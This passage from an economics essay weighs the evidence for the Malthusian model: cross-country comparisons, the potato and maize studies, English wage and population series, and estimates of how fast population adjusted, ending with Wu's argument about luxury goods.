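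By Guthmann's count, Europe had no such towns in the early first millennium BC. At the Roman peak it had more than 400, with 7 million inhabitants, but only 30 or 40 were left by the seventh century. The number had recovered to about 400 just before the Black Death and reached 1,100 by the late eighteenth century. Around 300 BC, 30 to 35% of Greeks lived in towns, about the same share as in Europe in the early twentieth century. Guthmann sees centuries of progress and decline in these figures, and no tendency to settle at a subsistence level.

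The share of people living in towns can help estimate farm productivity. Persson calculates that if this share rises from 5 to 20%, and townspeople's incomes rise further above farmers', output per farm worker must more than triple. If the country imports a tenth of its food, output per farm worker must rise 2.2-fold. But the urban share can be a poor guide to how many people farm. Clark used the occupations in men's wills to show that only about 60% of Englishmen worked in farming and similar activities in 1570, when 3.5% of people lived in towns. At that time, most craftsmen and traders lived in villages. By 1800 the urban share had risen to about 20%, but 46% of men still worked in farming and similar activities. Guthmann says that urbanization closely tracks reconstructed national income, but researchers use urbanization to construct some of those income series, so they would match to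 some extent anyway.

In a post of February 2023, Guthmann described three great cycles of rising and falling incomes over four thousand years. DeLong (2023) replied in *Yes* by simulating a Malthusian economy that chance keeps disturbing. Technology improves by 5% a century and α is one half. Population grows by 1% a year when income is 40% above subsistence, and proportionally faster or slower at other incomes. Each year also brings a random shock, such as a plague or a mild winter. In the run that DeLong shows, these shocks alone cause income per head to rise for 500 years and then crash, after which it changes little for 400 years.

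DeLong's figure of 0.25 for the strength of the population response seems to be wrong. Taken literally, it makes population grow by 10% a year, not 1%, when income is 40% above subsistence. At 10%, income would return halfway to equilibrium in about six years, and waves lasting centuries would be very unlikely. At 1%, it would take about 55 years, and a run of luck could last much longer. Whether DeLong's defence works therefore depends on how quickly real populations responded to income.

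Shocks to population also don't fit the Greek case, where income and population rose together, because they move the two in opposite directions. A plague makes the survivors richer, and a series of mild winters produces more people and lower incomes. Guthmann cites estimates that Greek population density increased from 3 or 4 people per square kilometre in the ninth century BC to between 40 and 45 in the fourth. With α at one half and unchanged technology, this increase would have cut income by about 70%. For income to rise by half instead, as in Morris's lower estimate, the technology level would have had to increase about fivefold in five centuries, far faster than DeLong's 5% a century. The alternative is that early Greece had so much spare land that crowding hardly reduced incomes. Persson makes this point about the world in general, and doubts that land was scarce when farming began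 and the world had about 8 million people.

DeLong accepts that more than chance was at work in Greece and Rome. He says that luxuries, late marriage and female infanticide can raise income in a Malthusian economy, as can a large trading area or an imperial peace that makes investment more rewarding. Guthmann was not persuaded, and in July 2023 published a post, subtitled "Perhaps not really," questioning whether the Malthusian model is needed.

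DeLong is right that long rises and collapses in income don't refute the model. Guthmann's version assumes a single subsistence level "valid for all times and cultures", but as one of his readers pointed out, Clark's does not. However, DeLong's defence allows for random shocks, changing customs and changing tastes. A model that allows for all of these can fit almost any history of income, so the history of income can't confirm it either. The model could still be refuted by showing that one of its two assumptions, about land and about families, is false. DeLong also says that population may take up to 500 years to catch up with a gain in income. If so, some gains lasted for twenty generations, and "trap" does not describe those people's lives well.

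## Did more productive places become more crowded or richer?

Comparing many countries at the same date is a harder test of the Malthusian model than following income in one country. If premise 2 is right, places with better land or technology should be more densely populated but not much richer. If population did not respond to income, they should be richer instead.

### Countries that started farming early

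Ashraf and Galor made this comparison for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They took population figures from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and income per head from Maddison. Technology was harder to measure. Crowded societies may also invent more, so a correlation between technology and density would not show which caused which.

The stand-in for technology was the number of years since most people within a country's modern borders took up settled farming. Jared Diamond had argued that societies that farmed earlier could sooner support people who grew no food, and that these people developed writing, science and cities. The stand-in seems reasonable, because in the year 1000, countries with a 1% longer history of farming tended to score almost 0.4% higher for communications and transport, though only 0.07% higher for industry.

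Ashraf and Galor then compared countries on the same continent, allowing for latitude and access to coasts and rivers. Across 147 countries in 1500, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with 1.09% more people per square kilometre. So a country where farming began 5,500 years ago would have been about 11% more densely settled in 1500 than one where it began 5,000 years ago. Land that scored 1% higher on a measure combining the share of arable land with soil and temperature was associated with 0.58% more people per square kilometre.

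Early farming might still go with later crowding for some other reason, such as skills that led some peoples both to farm early and to prosper afterwards. To rule this out, Ashraf and Galor used instrumental variables, which here means factors that influenced when farming began but had no other effect on density thousands of years later. Their instruments were the numbers of domesticable wild plant and animal species in each region.

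Ashraf and Galor used each country's wild species and geography to predict when it took up farming. They then compared population density with the predicted date instead of the actual one. Prehistoric people did not choose which grasses and animals lived around them, so the predicted date should not reflect their skills.

For the 96 countries with species counts, this raised the estimate for 1500 to 2.08%, from 1.39% for the same countries without the instruments. Ashraf and Galor think the increase reflects errors in the recorded dates of farming, which weaken an ordinary comparison. The earlier years give a similar picture:

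| Change in population density with | Year 1 | Year 1000 | Year 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more years since farming began | 1.93% | 1.48% | 1.09% |
| The same, using wild species as instruments | 3.46% | 2.93% | 2.08% |
| 1% better land | 0.39% | 0.50% | 0.58% |
| Countries (with instruments) | 128 (83) | 142 (94) | 147 (96) |

The advantage of an early start shrank over time, which is what we would expect if latecomers gradually caught up.

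The instruments work only if wild species affected later density solely through the date of farming. Ashraf and Galor point out that once crops and livestock had spread, some of the best farmland was far from where the species were native. In their test, the plant and animal counts also gave compatible results, but the test can't detect a fault that both counts share. If early domestication also affected which diseases people carried, for example, both counts could bias the estimates in the same direction.

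Even so, the link between productivity and crowding looks solid. It appears at three dates, for both land and technology, and with or without the instruments. Ashraf and Galor also found it with a direct index of past technology.

### Were the crowded countries richer?

There is much less evidence on income. Maddison's figures cover only 31 of the countries in 1500. Of those, 16 are in Europe, and the only African countries are Egypt and Morocco. Ashraf and Galor re-estimated the effects on density for these smaller groups to compare density and income in the same countries. The ranges below are approximate 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

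| | Year 1 | Year 1000 | Year 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 29 | 26 | 31 |
| **1% more years since farming began** | | | |
| Change in density | 1.01% | 0.83% | 1.34% |
| Change in income per head | 0.11% | 0.07% | 0.16% |
| Range for income | −0.03 to 0.25% | −0.02 to 0.16% | −0.11 to 0.43% |
| **1% better land** | | | |
| Change in density | 0.68% | 0.36% | 0.58% |
| Change in income per head | 0.00% | −0.02% | 0.04% |
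| Range for income | −0.05 to 0.05% | −0.07 to 0.03% | −0.01 to 0.09% |

None of the income effects is statistically different from zero, and Ashraf and Galor conclude that productive societies had more people, not higher living standards. But an insignificant result in a sample of 31 countries does not prove that there was no effect. If people in one country had farmed for twice as long as people in another, the central estimates for 1500 imply that the first country was two and a half times as densely settled and 12% richer. The range for income runs from 7% poorer to 34% richer, and a gap at the top of that range would have mattered a good deal to the people living there.

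The estimates for land are more precise. Doubling the quality of land would have raised population density in 1500 by half, but income by about 6% at most.

The production equation gives a rough idea of how much of the gain from better technology went into population. With α at one half, 1.34% more density should lower income by about 0.67%. Income was instead 0.16% higher, so technology must have been about 0.83% better. On these figures, crowding absorbed about four fifths of the gain. If the true income effect was at the top of its range, crowding absorbed about three fifths. Either figure is compatible with Yglesias's argument, but Clark's stronger claim, that technology left living standards no higher, holds only if the income effect was very close to zero.

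### Can Maddison's figures test Malthus?

The income estimates depend on the quality of Maddison's data. He assumed an income of around $400 for nearly every country in the year 1000, so the comparison for that year could hardly have shown a large effect. Ashraf and Galor recognised that the figures might have Malthusian assumptions built into them, and they checked for this in several ways.

They first looked at how much the figures vary. Incomes in 1500 vary a good deal across countries, and most countries' incomes had changed since 1000, which would be odd if Maddison had simply assumed stagnation. This is somewhat reassuring, but figures can vary without containing much information about 1500. For example, for the five countries to which Maddison gave a single growth rate, the income gaps in 1500 are just the 1820 gaps projected backwards.

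Ashraf and Galor also gave less weight to countries that shared an identical income figure with others. In a separate check, they gave more weight to countries with large populations. All six estimates of the effect of the age of farming on income were higher than the originals. The largest was 0.29%, for the year 1, and the two for the year 1000 became weakly significant. As Ashraf and Galor stress, these effects are still far smaller than the effects on density. But the checks move the results away from zero, and reweighting can't make up for the income data Maddison lacked.

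Louis Putterman, who compiled the dates when farming began, found that countries with a longer farming history were significantly richer in 1500. Ashraf and Galor call this result spurious because it disappears when they compare countries only within continents. Their approach is more cautious, since continents differ in many ways besides the age of their farming. But it also discards much of the variation in when farming began, which makes a real effect harder to find.

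The other choice is whether to treat towns as a sign of higher incomes. Many economists, including Guthmann, use the share of people living in towns as a substitute for missing income data. Ashraf and Galor report that countries with a longer farming history were both more urban and more crowded in 1500. They don't count the greater urban share as evidence of higher incomes, because they expect dense and technologically advanced societies to have more towns whatever their living standards. A reader who uses towns as a guide to income would take the same result as evidence that these countries were richer.

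### Births or migration?

People can also fill up a productive region by moving there. If they moved freely until wages were the same everywhere, productive places would be more crowded but no richer, even if income had no effect on births and deaths. The comparisons so far can't separate the effect of migration from Malthus's mechanism.

Ashraf and Galor tried to separate the Malthusian explanation from migration by looking at changes over time. If migration were the whole explanation, better technology in one place should raise incomes everywhere, because workers who leave a poor region make labour scarcer there. In the Malthusian model, better technology should not raise incomes anywhere in the long run. They found that countries whose technology improved more between 1000 BC and AD 1 had faster population growth over the following thousand years. Income did not rise more in those countries,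 and it did not rise generally.

The population result is useful and covers 126 countries. The income result covers 26 and depends on Maddison's very weak figures for AD 1 and 1000, so it does little to rule out migration as an explanation. However, migration is unlikely to explain differences between distant countries, because most people could not travel far.

### The potato

A new crop is a cleaner test than how long a place has farmed, because it arrives at a known time and suits some places better than others. Malthus worried in 1798 that the potato would only increase the number of poor people.

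In *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization*, Nunn and Qian (2011) studied the potato's effects in Europe, Asia, Africa and Oceania. The potato came from South America, and a hospital in Seville was buying potatoes by 1573. Europeans distrusted it at first, partly because it belongs to the nightshade family and its lumpy, discoloured skin reminded them of leprosy. Farmers began to grow it widely only around 1700. On English farms in the 1760s, an acre of potatoes yielded roughly three times as much energy as an acre of wheat, barley or oats, and half an acre could feed a family of five. Potatoes needed more work per acre, but apparently no more per calorie.

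Nunn and Qian compared 130 countries at twelve dates between 1000 and 1900. They measured how much land in each country had soil and climate suitable for potatoes, rather than how many potatoes were grown, because the decision to grow them might depend on how badly people needed food. They then tested whether population grew faster after 1700, relative to its earlier path, in countries with more suitable land. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between countries and any change that affected all of them equally.

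Before 1700, having more land suitable for potatoes made little difference to a country's population growth. After that, the difference grew steadily. On average between 1750 and 1900, 1% more suitable land was associated with 0.032% more people. Some countries had a great deal of suitable land and others had none, and by this estimate a country with a million hectares had about 25% more people than an otherwise similar country with none. By Nunn and Qian's calculation, the Old World owed roughly 25% of its population growth from 1700 to 1900 to the potato.

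Nunn and Qian also credit the potato with 27 to 34% of the rise in the share of people living in cities of at least 40,000. They treat this share as a proxy for income, so on their reading the potato made people richer as well as more numerous, contrary to the simple model. But population responded soon after 1700, whereas the effect on cities was small until after 1850. They suggest that Malthus's mechanism may have weakened in the nineteenth century, so that population growth no longer cancelled the whole gain. Their eighteenth-century results, which bear most directly on premise 2, look Malthusian.

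There is also direct evidence that some people benefited early. Nunn and Qian studied the heights of 13,646 French soldiers born between 1658 and 1770. In places where the land was fully suitable for potatoes, men born after 1700 were between 0.4 and 0.8 inches taller than they would otherwise have been. The model allows for a temporary gain like this, but the records stop in 1770, too early to show whether it lasted.

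The main weakness of the study is that much of the best potato land is in Europe, which pulled ahead of other continents after 1700 for many other reasons. Nunn and Qian therefore repeated the analysis using only differences within continents. With their usual geographical controls, the population estimate fell from 0.032 to 0.020, with a standard error of 0.013. The new estimate is not significant by the usual standard, although they describe the estimates as slightly smaller but still significant. It would also lower the potato's share of population growth to roughly a sixth. Firmer support comes from their comparison of cities within the same European country, where a 1% increase in nearby potato land went with 0.029% more inhabitants.

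### Maize in China and Africa

In China, by contrast, people adopted a new crop without industrialising. Chen and Kung (2016), in *Of Maize and Men*, found that maize increased China's population but had no pronounced effect on real wages or the share of people living in towns.

Maize reached China in the sixteenth century and suited more than half of the country's land, compared with about a tenth for the potato. To find out when farmers adopted it, Chen and Kung went through 1,119 local gazetteers, official volumes that listed each area's produce, and noted when maize first appeared. This gave them adoption dates for 267 prefectures, the administrative level below provinces. Only 36 prefectures had maize by 1650, about half had it by 1776, and nearly all had it by 1910.

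Chen and Kung compared population density before and after the adoption of maize at six dates between 1600 and 1910. Prefectures that adopted maize became about 17% denser than those that had not. The estimate fell to about 10% when they allowed each prefecture its own underlying trend. From the lower figure, they calculated that maize accounted for nearly 19% of China's population growth between 1776 and 1910, or about 20 million people. That number is plausible because maize occupied about 5% of China's cropland in the 1910s, and 20 million was about 5% of its population.

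Chen and Kung also checked whether something else could explain the result. Maize still had an effect after they accounted for wars and epidemics, which reduced population. Fast-ripening rice did not explain the result either, because maize had an even larger effect in the north, where that rice would not grow. When they gave prefectures random dates for adopting maize, thousands of times, fewer than 5% of the trials produced an equally strong result.

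Farmers chose when to plant maize, however, and they may have turned to it because their villages were already filling up. *明清以来美洲粮食作物经济地理研究*, a Chinese work on the economic geography of American food crops since the Ming and Qing dynasties, argues that population growth came first. It follows the economist Ester Boserup, who held that population pressure leads people to produce more food. Chen and Kung reply that prefectures that were crowded in 1600 were no more likely to adopt maize, and that adopters' populations were not growing unusually fast beforehand. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because they have no population figures between 1600 and 1776, and about half of the prefectures adopted maize before 1776. Those prefectures have at most one population figure from before adoption, which is too few to show a trend.

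The potato study is less open to this objection because soil and climate don't depend on population pressure. Both mechanisms can also operate together, since hungry villages may adopt a crop sooner and the crop may then allow them to grow further. Boserup's argument challenges the idea that technology arrives independently of population more than it challenges the claim that extra food supports extra people.

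If maize caused the growth, China fit the Malthusian model better and for longer than the potato countries did. In the nineteenth century, China's population growth was still using up the gains from a new crop, while cities were growing quickly in countries with good potato land. The difference probably has more to do with industry and changing family patterns in Europe than with the crops. It also suggests that more food and more people were not enough to start an industrial revolution.

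*Maize and Precolonial Africa* (2018), a CESifo working paper, reports that maize raised both population density in Africa and the number of people whom slave traders shipped across the Atlantic, with little sign of economic growth. Because some of the additional people were shipped away, density alone understates how many more people maize supported. The lack of growth is also a less clear test of Malthus in Africa than in China, since the slave trade could have kept Africans poor even where they had enough land.

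## How strongly and how fast population responded to income

The comparisons between countries cover such long periods that they would show the same results even if population took centuries to respond to income. But the speed of the response determines how many generations benefit from an improvement. Measuring it requires long records of wages and population from the same place, and England has some of the best.

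### Wages and population in England

Bouscasse and colleagues plotted the real day wages of unskilled English building workers against population, decade by decade, from 1250 to the 1860s. Until 1300, population grew and wages fell. Plagues then halved the population by 1450, and wages rose steeply. Over the next century and a half, the population recovered and wages fell again. By 1630, both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

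In England, the same number of people on the same land earned no more in 1630 than in 1300. If technology had improved between those dates, they should have earned more. The simplest explanation is that England had moved back and forth along a single labour demand curve, which gives the wage that employers pay at each population size. During the seventeenth century, wages rose above the level this curve would predict for the population.

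To measure technology this way, Bouscasse and colleagues needed the slope of the curve. They could not take it from just any two dates, because technology may have changed between them and because wages and population affect each other. So they used the Black Death of 1348, which killed people for reasons that had little to do with wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level. For each 1% fall in population, wages rose by about 0.70%. At that slope, losing a third of the population raises wages by about a third.

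The figure of 0.70 combines the effects of land and capital. After a plague, each survivor has more land and, in time, more livestock, buildings and other capital. When Bouscasse and colleagues separate the two, the land exponent α is 0.54, or 0.49 if they allow for changes in the number of days people worked.

Estimating α from two decades has weaknesses. If the plague also let labourers bargain for a larger share of output, as Persson argues, wages rose more than the extra land alone would explain, and the estimate of α is too high. The estimate also depends on the death toll. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the Black Death reduced the population by 32%, whereas Deseau (2023), in *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*, cites an estimate that it killed 62.5% of the English. The same rise in wages after a much larger loss of people would imply a smaller α. As a check, Bouscasse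 and colleagues estimated the slope from all six centuries, and their results for productivity hardly changed.

The effect of crowding is clear in the English data, though its exact size is uncertain. The claim about land in premise 2 therefore has good support, at least for England.

### No measurable progress before 1600

With the slope known, Bouscasse and colleagues could work out how much of each change in wages came from population and treat the lasting part of the remainder as a change in productivity. They did this with several versions of their model:

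| Productivity growth per decade | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land becoming less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

They prefer the last version. If they also allow for changes in days worked, its growth rates after 1600 rise to 3% and 6%. In all the versions, growth most likely began around 1600, but the date is uncertain. In the simplest version, the probability that it began before the English Civil War of 1642 is only about 59%.

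England went about 350 years with no measurable improvement in productivity, which is hard to reconcile with the view that technology advanced steadily. Movable type spread across Europe during that time, but a measure based on wages and population would miss most of the benefit of printed books. It should still reflect better ploughs and crop rotations.

English technology may have improved before 1600, but too slowly to measure. The 95% range for its growth in that period runs from −1% to 1% per decade. Bouscasse and colleagues note that this range includes the rate of about 0.4% per decade implied by the economist Michael Kremer's world population figures. It also includes DeLong's guess of 5% a century. At that rate, English technology would have improved by about 19% between 1250 and 1600, too little for these data to distinguish from zero.

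The eighteenth century fits Yglesias's argument much better. Real day wages in England fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, although productivity grew substantially. Bouscasse and colleagues think rapid population growth cancelled out the gains, whereas Friedrich Engels blamed such stagnation on capitalists taking them.

### Clark's and Allen's estimates

Clark had earlier estimated productivity by averaging changes in wages, land rents and the return on capital. If workers, landowners and owners of capital all receive more for what they supply, the economy must be producing more from the same inputs. Clark's series implies that England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Robert Allen, who measured farm output and inputs directly, found that agricultural productivity rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a 95% rise for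 the whole economy over the same period.

Clark's result is hard to believe, since England had steam engines and railways by 1850. Clark himself wrote that the swings in the series, unless they were measurement error, "imply quite inexplicable fluctuations in the performance of the preindustrial economy". Some were errors, including a drop of about 22% between the 1540s and 1550s, which Bouscasse and colleagues traced to a mistake in the version Clark published in 2010. Clark corrected it in 2016.

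The remaining differences come partly from how the two methods weight wages, rents and capital, and partly from the data. Rents before about 1650 are especially doubtful because feudal arrangements between landlords and tenants were complicated. Clark's first rent series falls by 32% between 1250 and 1500, while his revised series rises by 45%. Clark also assumes that 34% of the population worked, for 300 days a year, in every century. Bouscasse and colleagues avoid these problems by relying mainly on wages and population, which historians have measured better. But they take their wage data and most of their pre-1540 population data from Clark, so the two studies are less independent than their different conclusions suggest.

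Clark calculated his population totals for that period by assuming that productivity did not grow between 1520 and 1540, so using them to show that productivity was flat would have been circular. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore took only the trend Clark had found in village and manor records, and estimated the overall population level themselves. They got similar results with Broadberry and colleagues' population figures.

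### Coal and the falling role of land

Before steam power, most energy came from land, which grew food for people and draught animals and wood for fuel. Coal loosened the limit that land set on energy use. It supplied about half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700. In 1850 it supplied 92%, and total energy use was more than ten times as large.

Bouscasse and colleagues use land rents to infer how much less important land became in production. After 1760 the number of workers and the stock of capital grew enormously, but rents rose only modestly. If land had remained as important as before, landowners should have been able to charge much more for it. In the preferred version of the model, α, which measures land's importance in production, falls from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860.

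This is why the estimate of productivity growth after 1810 drops from 16% to 5% per decade in the table. When land matters less, a growing population pushes wages down less, so less technological progress is needed to explain why wages rose. Whether to call land's declining importance progress is partly a matter of definition. Someone who regards the steam engine as an advance in technology could reasonably count it along with the productivity growth.

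The model keeps α constant until 1760 because there are no suitable figures for capital before then. But coal's share of energy rose from about a tenth in 1560 to a half in 1700. Some of the productivity growth that Bouscasse and colleagues find after 1600 may therefore reflect a fall in the importance of land before 1760.

### How slowly population responded

The half-life of an economy is the time it takes to return halfway to equilibrium after a shock. Suppose a plague raises incomes to 40% above equilibrium and the half-life is 115 years. After 115 years incomes are still about 18% above equilibrium, and after 230 years about 9%.

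In the simple model, the economy closes a fraction αγ of the remaining gap every decade, so

half-life ≈ 0.69 / (αγ) decades

With α at 0.49 and γ at 0.09, this gives 157 years. Adding capital shortens it to 115 years, because a plague then raises incomes more and the population recovers faster.

The 115-year half-life estimate depends on how many days a year people worked. Day wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, but population hardly responded. If the working year was constant, families became far richer without having many more surviving children, so the best estimate of γ is only 0.03 and the half-life is 356 years. Humphries and Weisdorf believe people used their higher wages to take more time off. If so, yearly income rose by only 70%, which makes the weak response less surprising. γ is then 0.09, and a doubling of income adds about 6 percentage points to population growth per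 decade.

The lower estimate of γ has a 95% range from −0.06 to 0.12, so it is compatible with either a substantial response or none. The higher estimate's range, from 0.05 to 0.14, excludes zero and corresponds to half-lives of very roughly 70 to 210 years. So this study's evidence that English families responded to income depends heavily on Humphries and Weisdorf's disputed figures for days worked.

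England's population growth after 1740 gives some support to those figures. The population rose from 6 million to almost 20 million in 120 years, and the model explains most of this growth when it allows the number of days worked per year to change. People worked more days, so their yearly incomes rose more than their daily wages.

Repeated plagues make γ harder to estimate. England's population did not recover for about 150 years after the Black Death, either because families responded weakly to high incomes or because disease kept killing the extra people. Bouscasse and colleagues allow for plagues and find that disease and other unfavourable shocks held population down until about 1500, but they still estimate a low γ. They suggest that births and deaths were not very sensitive to modest changes in income, or that richer parents spent more on each child instead of raising more children.

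Steady progress also raises wages further when population responds weakly to income. With α at 0.49 and γ at 0.09, progress of 3% per decade eventually makes wages about twice as high as they would be without it, since exp(0.03 / 0.0441) is about 2. With the estimates for a constant working year, α at 0.54 and γ at 0.03, wages end up more than six times as high.

The fall in α strengthened this effect. In the estimate that allows days worked to change, α was 0.22 by 1860. At that value, productivity growth of 6% per decade would eventually have raised wages eighteenfold, compared with fourfold at the old α. Bouscasse and colleagues stress that this would have happened even if richer families had continued to have more children.

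### A weak trap or a strong one?

Other studies of England also find slow adjustment. *Malthus in state space* (Lee and Anderson, 2002) used annual data from 1540 to 1870, and Bouscasse and colleagues report that its results imply a half-life of 107 years. The figure for a 2009 study by Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills, which covers the same period, is 431 years.

Deseau calculated a half-life for England from earlier estimates of how marriages, births and deaths responded to income. The middle estimates imply that 1% higher income adds 0.21% to the next generation through marriages and births and 0.10% through better survival. If α is one half, each generation closes about 15.5% of the gap, which gives a half-life of 112 years for generations of 25 years. The half-life is 230 years with the lower estimates of the responses and 64 years with the higher ones.

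In sharp contrast, Madsen, Robertson and Ye (2019), in *Malthus was right*, found a strong Malthusian trap that operated across countries and throughout the period from 900 to 1870. They used data on up to 17 countries to test whether incomes, wages and populations that were far from equilibrium moved back towards it. Their summary on the economics site VoxEU gives half-lives of 11 to 12 years and convergence rates of 2 to 3% a year. These don't match, because 2 to 3% a year implies half-lives of roughly 23 to 35 years. The shorter half-lives may be for wages and population and the slower rates for income, since Deseau lists their results as 11 years for wages, 12 for population and 29 for income.

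| Study | Coverage | Half-life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Bouscasse and colleagues, constant working year | England before industrialization | 356 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, changing days worked | England before industrialization | 115 |
| Lee and Anderson | England, 1540–1870 | 107 |
| Crafts and Mills | England, 1540–1870 | 431 |
| Deseau, from births, marriages and deaths | England | 112 |
| Deseau, from income per head | About a dozen countries, 1000–1800 | 121 |
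| Deseau, from population | 18 countries, 1000–1750 | 125 |
| Madsen and colleagues | Up to 17 countries | 11 to 29 |

A half-life of 12 years is hard to reconcile with how fast people can have children. If α is one half, it requires population to grow by almost 4% a year when incomes are 40% above equilibrium. DeLong's estimate for a well-fed pre-industrial population is 1.4%. A half-life of 29 years requires growth of about 1.6% at the same income, which is fast but not absurd.

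Wages drifted before the Industrial Revolution. Even Clark's day wages, which show little long-run growth, more than doubled and then fell back. This contradicts a premise of Madsen and colleagues, who argue on VoxEU that the trap must have been strong because wages were constant, whereas slow adjustment would have let them drift for centuries.

Deseau attributes the disagreement to data and statistical methods. Madsen and colleagues filled gaps in their data by interpolation and combined different kinds of sources, while Deseau used the published figures and mostly looked at changes over 50 years or more. Both measured how fast a series returns to its usual level. Errors in the data can make this return look too fast. If a historian's figure for 1500 is 20% too high and the one for 1550 is correct, income will seem to have returned to its usual level after a rise that never happened. Changes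 in the usual level itself have the opposite effect. If women start to marry later, income can stay high permanently, which may look like a very slow return.

Deseau tries to reduce the second problem by allowing for permanent differences between countries, changes common to all of them, and the development of their governments. The estimate from income per head still has a 95% range of 72 to 391 years. Deseau also gets about 133 years from the incomes of 1,000 simulated economies, but this adds little evidence because the simulations come from a Malthusian model.

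The speed of adjustment may also have differed between countries. Deseau's population data give half-lives of 48 years for Spain, 85 for England and 118 for Japan. Data on town populations give 31 years for Spain, 53 for Japan and 127 for Britain. The trap looks strong in Spain in both sets of data, but the figures for Japan change so much that a ranking would not be reliable.

Even in Spain, where Deseau finds a quick return to the usual level, Malthus's mechanism may not be the cause. In *Growth Recurring in Preindustrial Spain*, Prados de la Escosura, Álvarez-Nogal and Santiago-Caballero estimated yearly output and population for nearly 600 years and found that population and output per head rose and fell together. They see Spain as a frontier economy, with enough land that population could grow without lowering incomes. If they are right, the quick return must have another cause, such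 as the collapse they date to the 1570s.

Lee and Anderson explain that this is hard to settle because births, deaths, population and wages all affect one another, and historians can't directly observe changes in health or in the demand for labour. If the half-life was 356 years, the six centuries of English data also cover fewer than two half-lives, which makes it hard to tell a very slow return from no return.

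### Valencia after 1609

In 1609 the Spanish crown began to expel the Moriscos (Muslims who had converted to Christianity under pressure, and their descendants). They made up nearly a third of Valencia's population. Like the Black Death, the expulsion suddenly removed people but left the land, though it did not recur as plague did.

Chaney and Hornbeck (2016), in *Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era*, found that after the Moriscos were expelled in 1609, total output fell in the districts where they had lived, but output per head rose, as the Malthusian model predicts. Population growth should then have removed the difference, yet population and output per head had not fully converged with those of other districts by 1786, 177 years after the expulsion.

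With a half-life of 115 years, about a third of the original gap would remain after 177 years, so the delay alone is not surprising. With a half-life of 12 years, almost none of the gap would remain. But Chaney and Hornbeck suspect that local conditions also slowed recovery, including cultural differences and institutions that let the powerful take much of what people produced. Under such institutions, output per head could be high without ordinary families being well off.

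*Une perspective malthusienne du repeuplement après l'expulsion des Morisques d'Espagne, 1610-1800* (Marco-Gracia and Guerrouche, 2020) reports that more people moved away from villages resettled after the expulsion of the Moriscos than from other villages. Wills suggest that the resettled villages were poorer, which probably explains why people left. If lords took most of the extra output, the Malthusian model would not predict fast population growth, because families decide whether to marry, have children or move according to what they can keep.

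### Centuries and millennia

Most of the evidence supports a half-life of around a century, though it could be much longer in England and shorter elsewhere. To see what this means for flat incomes, suppose technology starts improving at a rate that would raise income per head by 5% a century if population stayed constant. The table shows how far income rises when population responds at different speeds.

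| Rise in income per head after | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No population response | 5% | 28% | 63% | 332% |
| Half-life of 356 years | 4.5% | 17% | 24% | 28% |
| Half-life of 115 years | 3.7% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Half-life of 12 years | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Over three thousand years, population growth absorbs nearly all of the gain even if the half-life is 356 years. Flat income from ancient Sumer to 1700 could therefore hide technological progress even if population responded only weakly to income.

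The argument that population growth used up the gain from better technology is much weaker over a single century. With a half-life of 115 years, people still have about three quarters of the gain after the first hundred years. If income stayed flat throughout a century in which technology had begun to improve quickly, population must also have been growing for some reason besides higher income, such as falling mortality, or something else must have pushed income down.

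Slow adjustment also supports DeLong's defence against Guthmann. In the simulation with population growth of 1% a year, the half-life was about 55 years. The half-lives estimated for England are longer, so chance shocks could keep incomes high or low for centuries, as Guthmann observed. Bouscasse and colleagues add that modest progress over a few centuries could have produced efflorescences such as those of Greece and Song China. But slow adjustment doesn't explain why progress sped up in those places, or why it stopped.

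The potato and maize results are harder to compare with these half-lives. Chen and Kung found that maize increased population density by about 10% without a pronounced effect on wages. With α at one half, the original rise in income would have been only about 5%, and part of that could easily have gone unnoticed in the wage data. The finding therefore might not mean that Chinese families responded faster than English ones.

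Population is a poor guide to technology over short periods, for the same reason that income is. England's population roughly doubled between 1450 and 1630 because the country was recovering from the plagues. Productivity hardly grew until the last few decades of that period, so Yglesias's claim that growing capability showed up in population growth would be wrong for most of it. The claim is much safer for world population over several thousand years, because that growth is far too large to be a recovery from earlier losses.

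## Luxuries, leisure and culture: gains that do not feed more people

Population growth can cancel an improvement only if the improvement leads to more births or fewer deaths, which is premise 3 of Yglesias's argument. Lemin Wu, an economist at Peking University, argues in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (2015) that because of this requirement, the Malthusian model can't explain flat incomes on its own.

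Wu imagines a world where people live on bread and flowers. Bread per person can't stay high for long, because well-fed families raise more children. But flowers don't feed anyone, so nothing in the model limits how many each person has. If flower growing had improved faster than bread making, living standards would have risen for thousands of years, even with population responding to food as Malthus said. In practice, the difference between luxuries and subsistence goods is one of degree. Beef is a luxury compared with potatoes but a subsistence good compared with diamonds.

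### Grain and cloth in the valley

Suppose each of the valley's 1,000 people gets 400 kg of grain and 10 yards of fine cloth a year. They enjoy wearing the cloth, but it does nothing for their health. They spend four fifths of their income on grain and one fifth on cloth. Cloth needs land for sheep or flax, and α is one half for both goods. The last column combines the two goods, weighted by spending.

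| | Population | Grain per person | Cloth per person | Living standard (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 400 kg | 10 yards | 100 |
| Grain technology doubles, at first | 1,000 | 800 kg | 10 yards | 174 |
| Grain technology doubles, in the end | 4,000 | 400 kg | 5 yards | 87 |
| Cloth technology doubles | 1,000 | 400 kg | 20 yards | 115 |
| Both double, in the end | 4,000 | 400 kg | 10 yards | 100 |

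Better cloth-making has no effect on population, so everyone keeps the gain. Better farming eventually leaves people slightly worse off, because four times as many people on the same land make only twice as much cloth. Wu thinks this happened when foragers became farmers.

In the long run, living standards grow at

β × (growth of luxury technology − growth of subsistence technology)

where β is the share of spending that goes on luxuries. They stay flat only if the two technologies improve at the same rate. If luxuries need less land than food does, even equal progress makes people richer. Singing needs hardly any land, so any lasting improvement in it would raise living standards.

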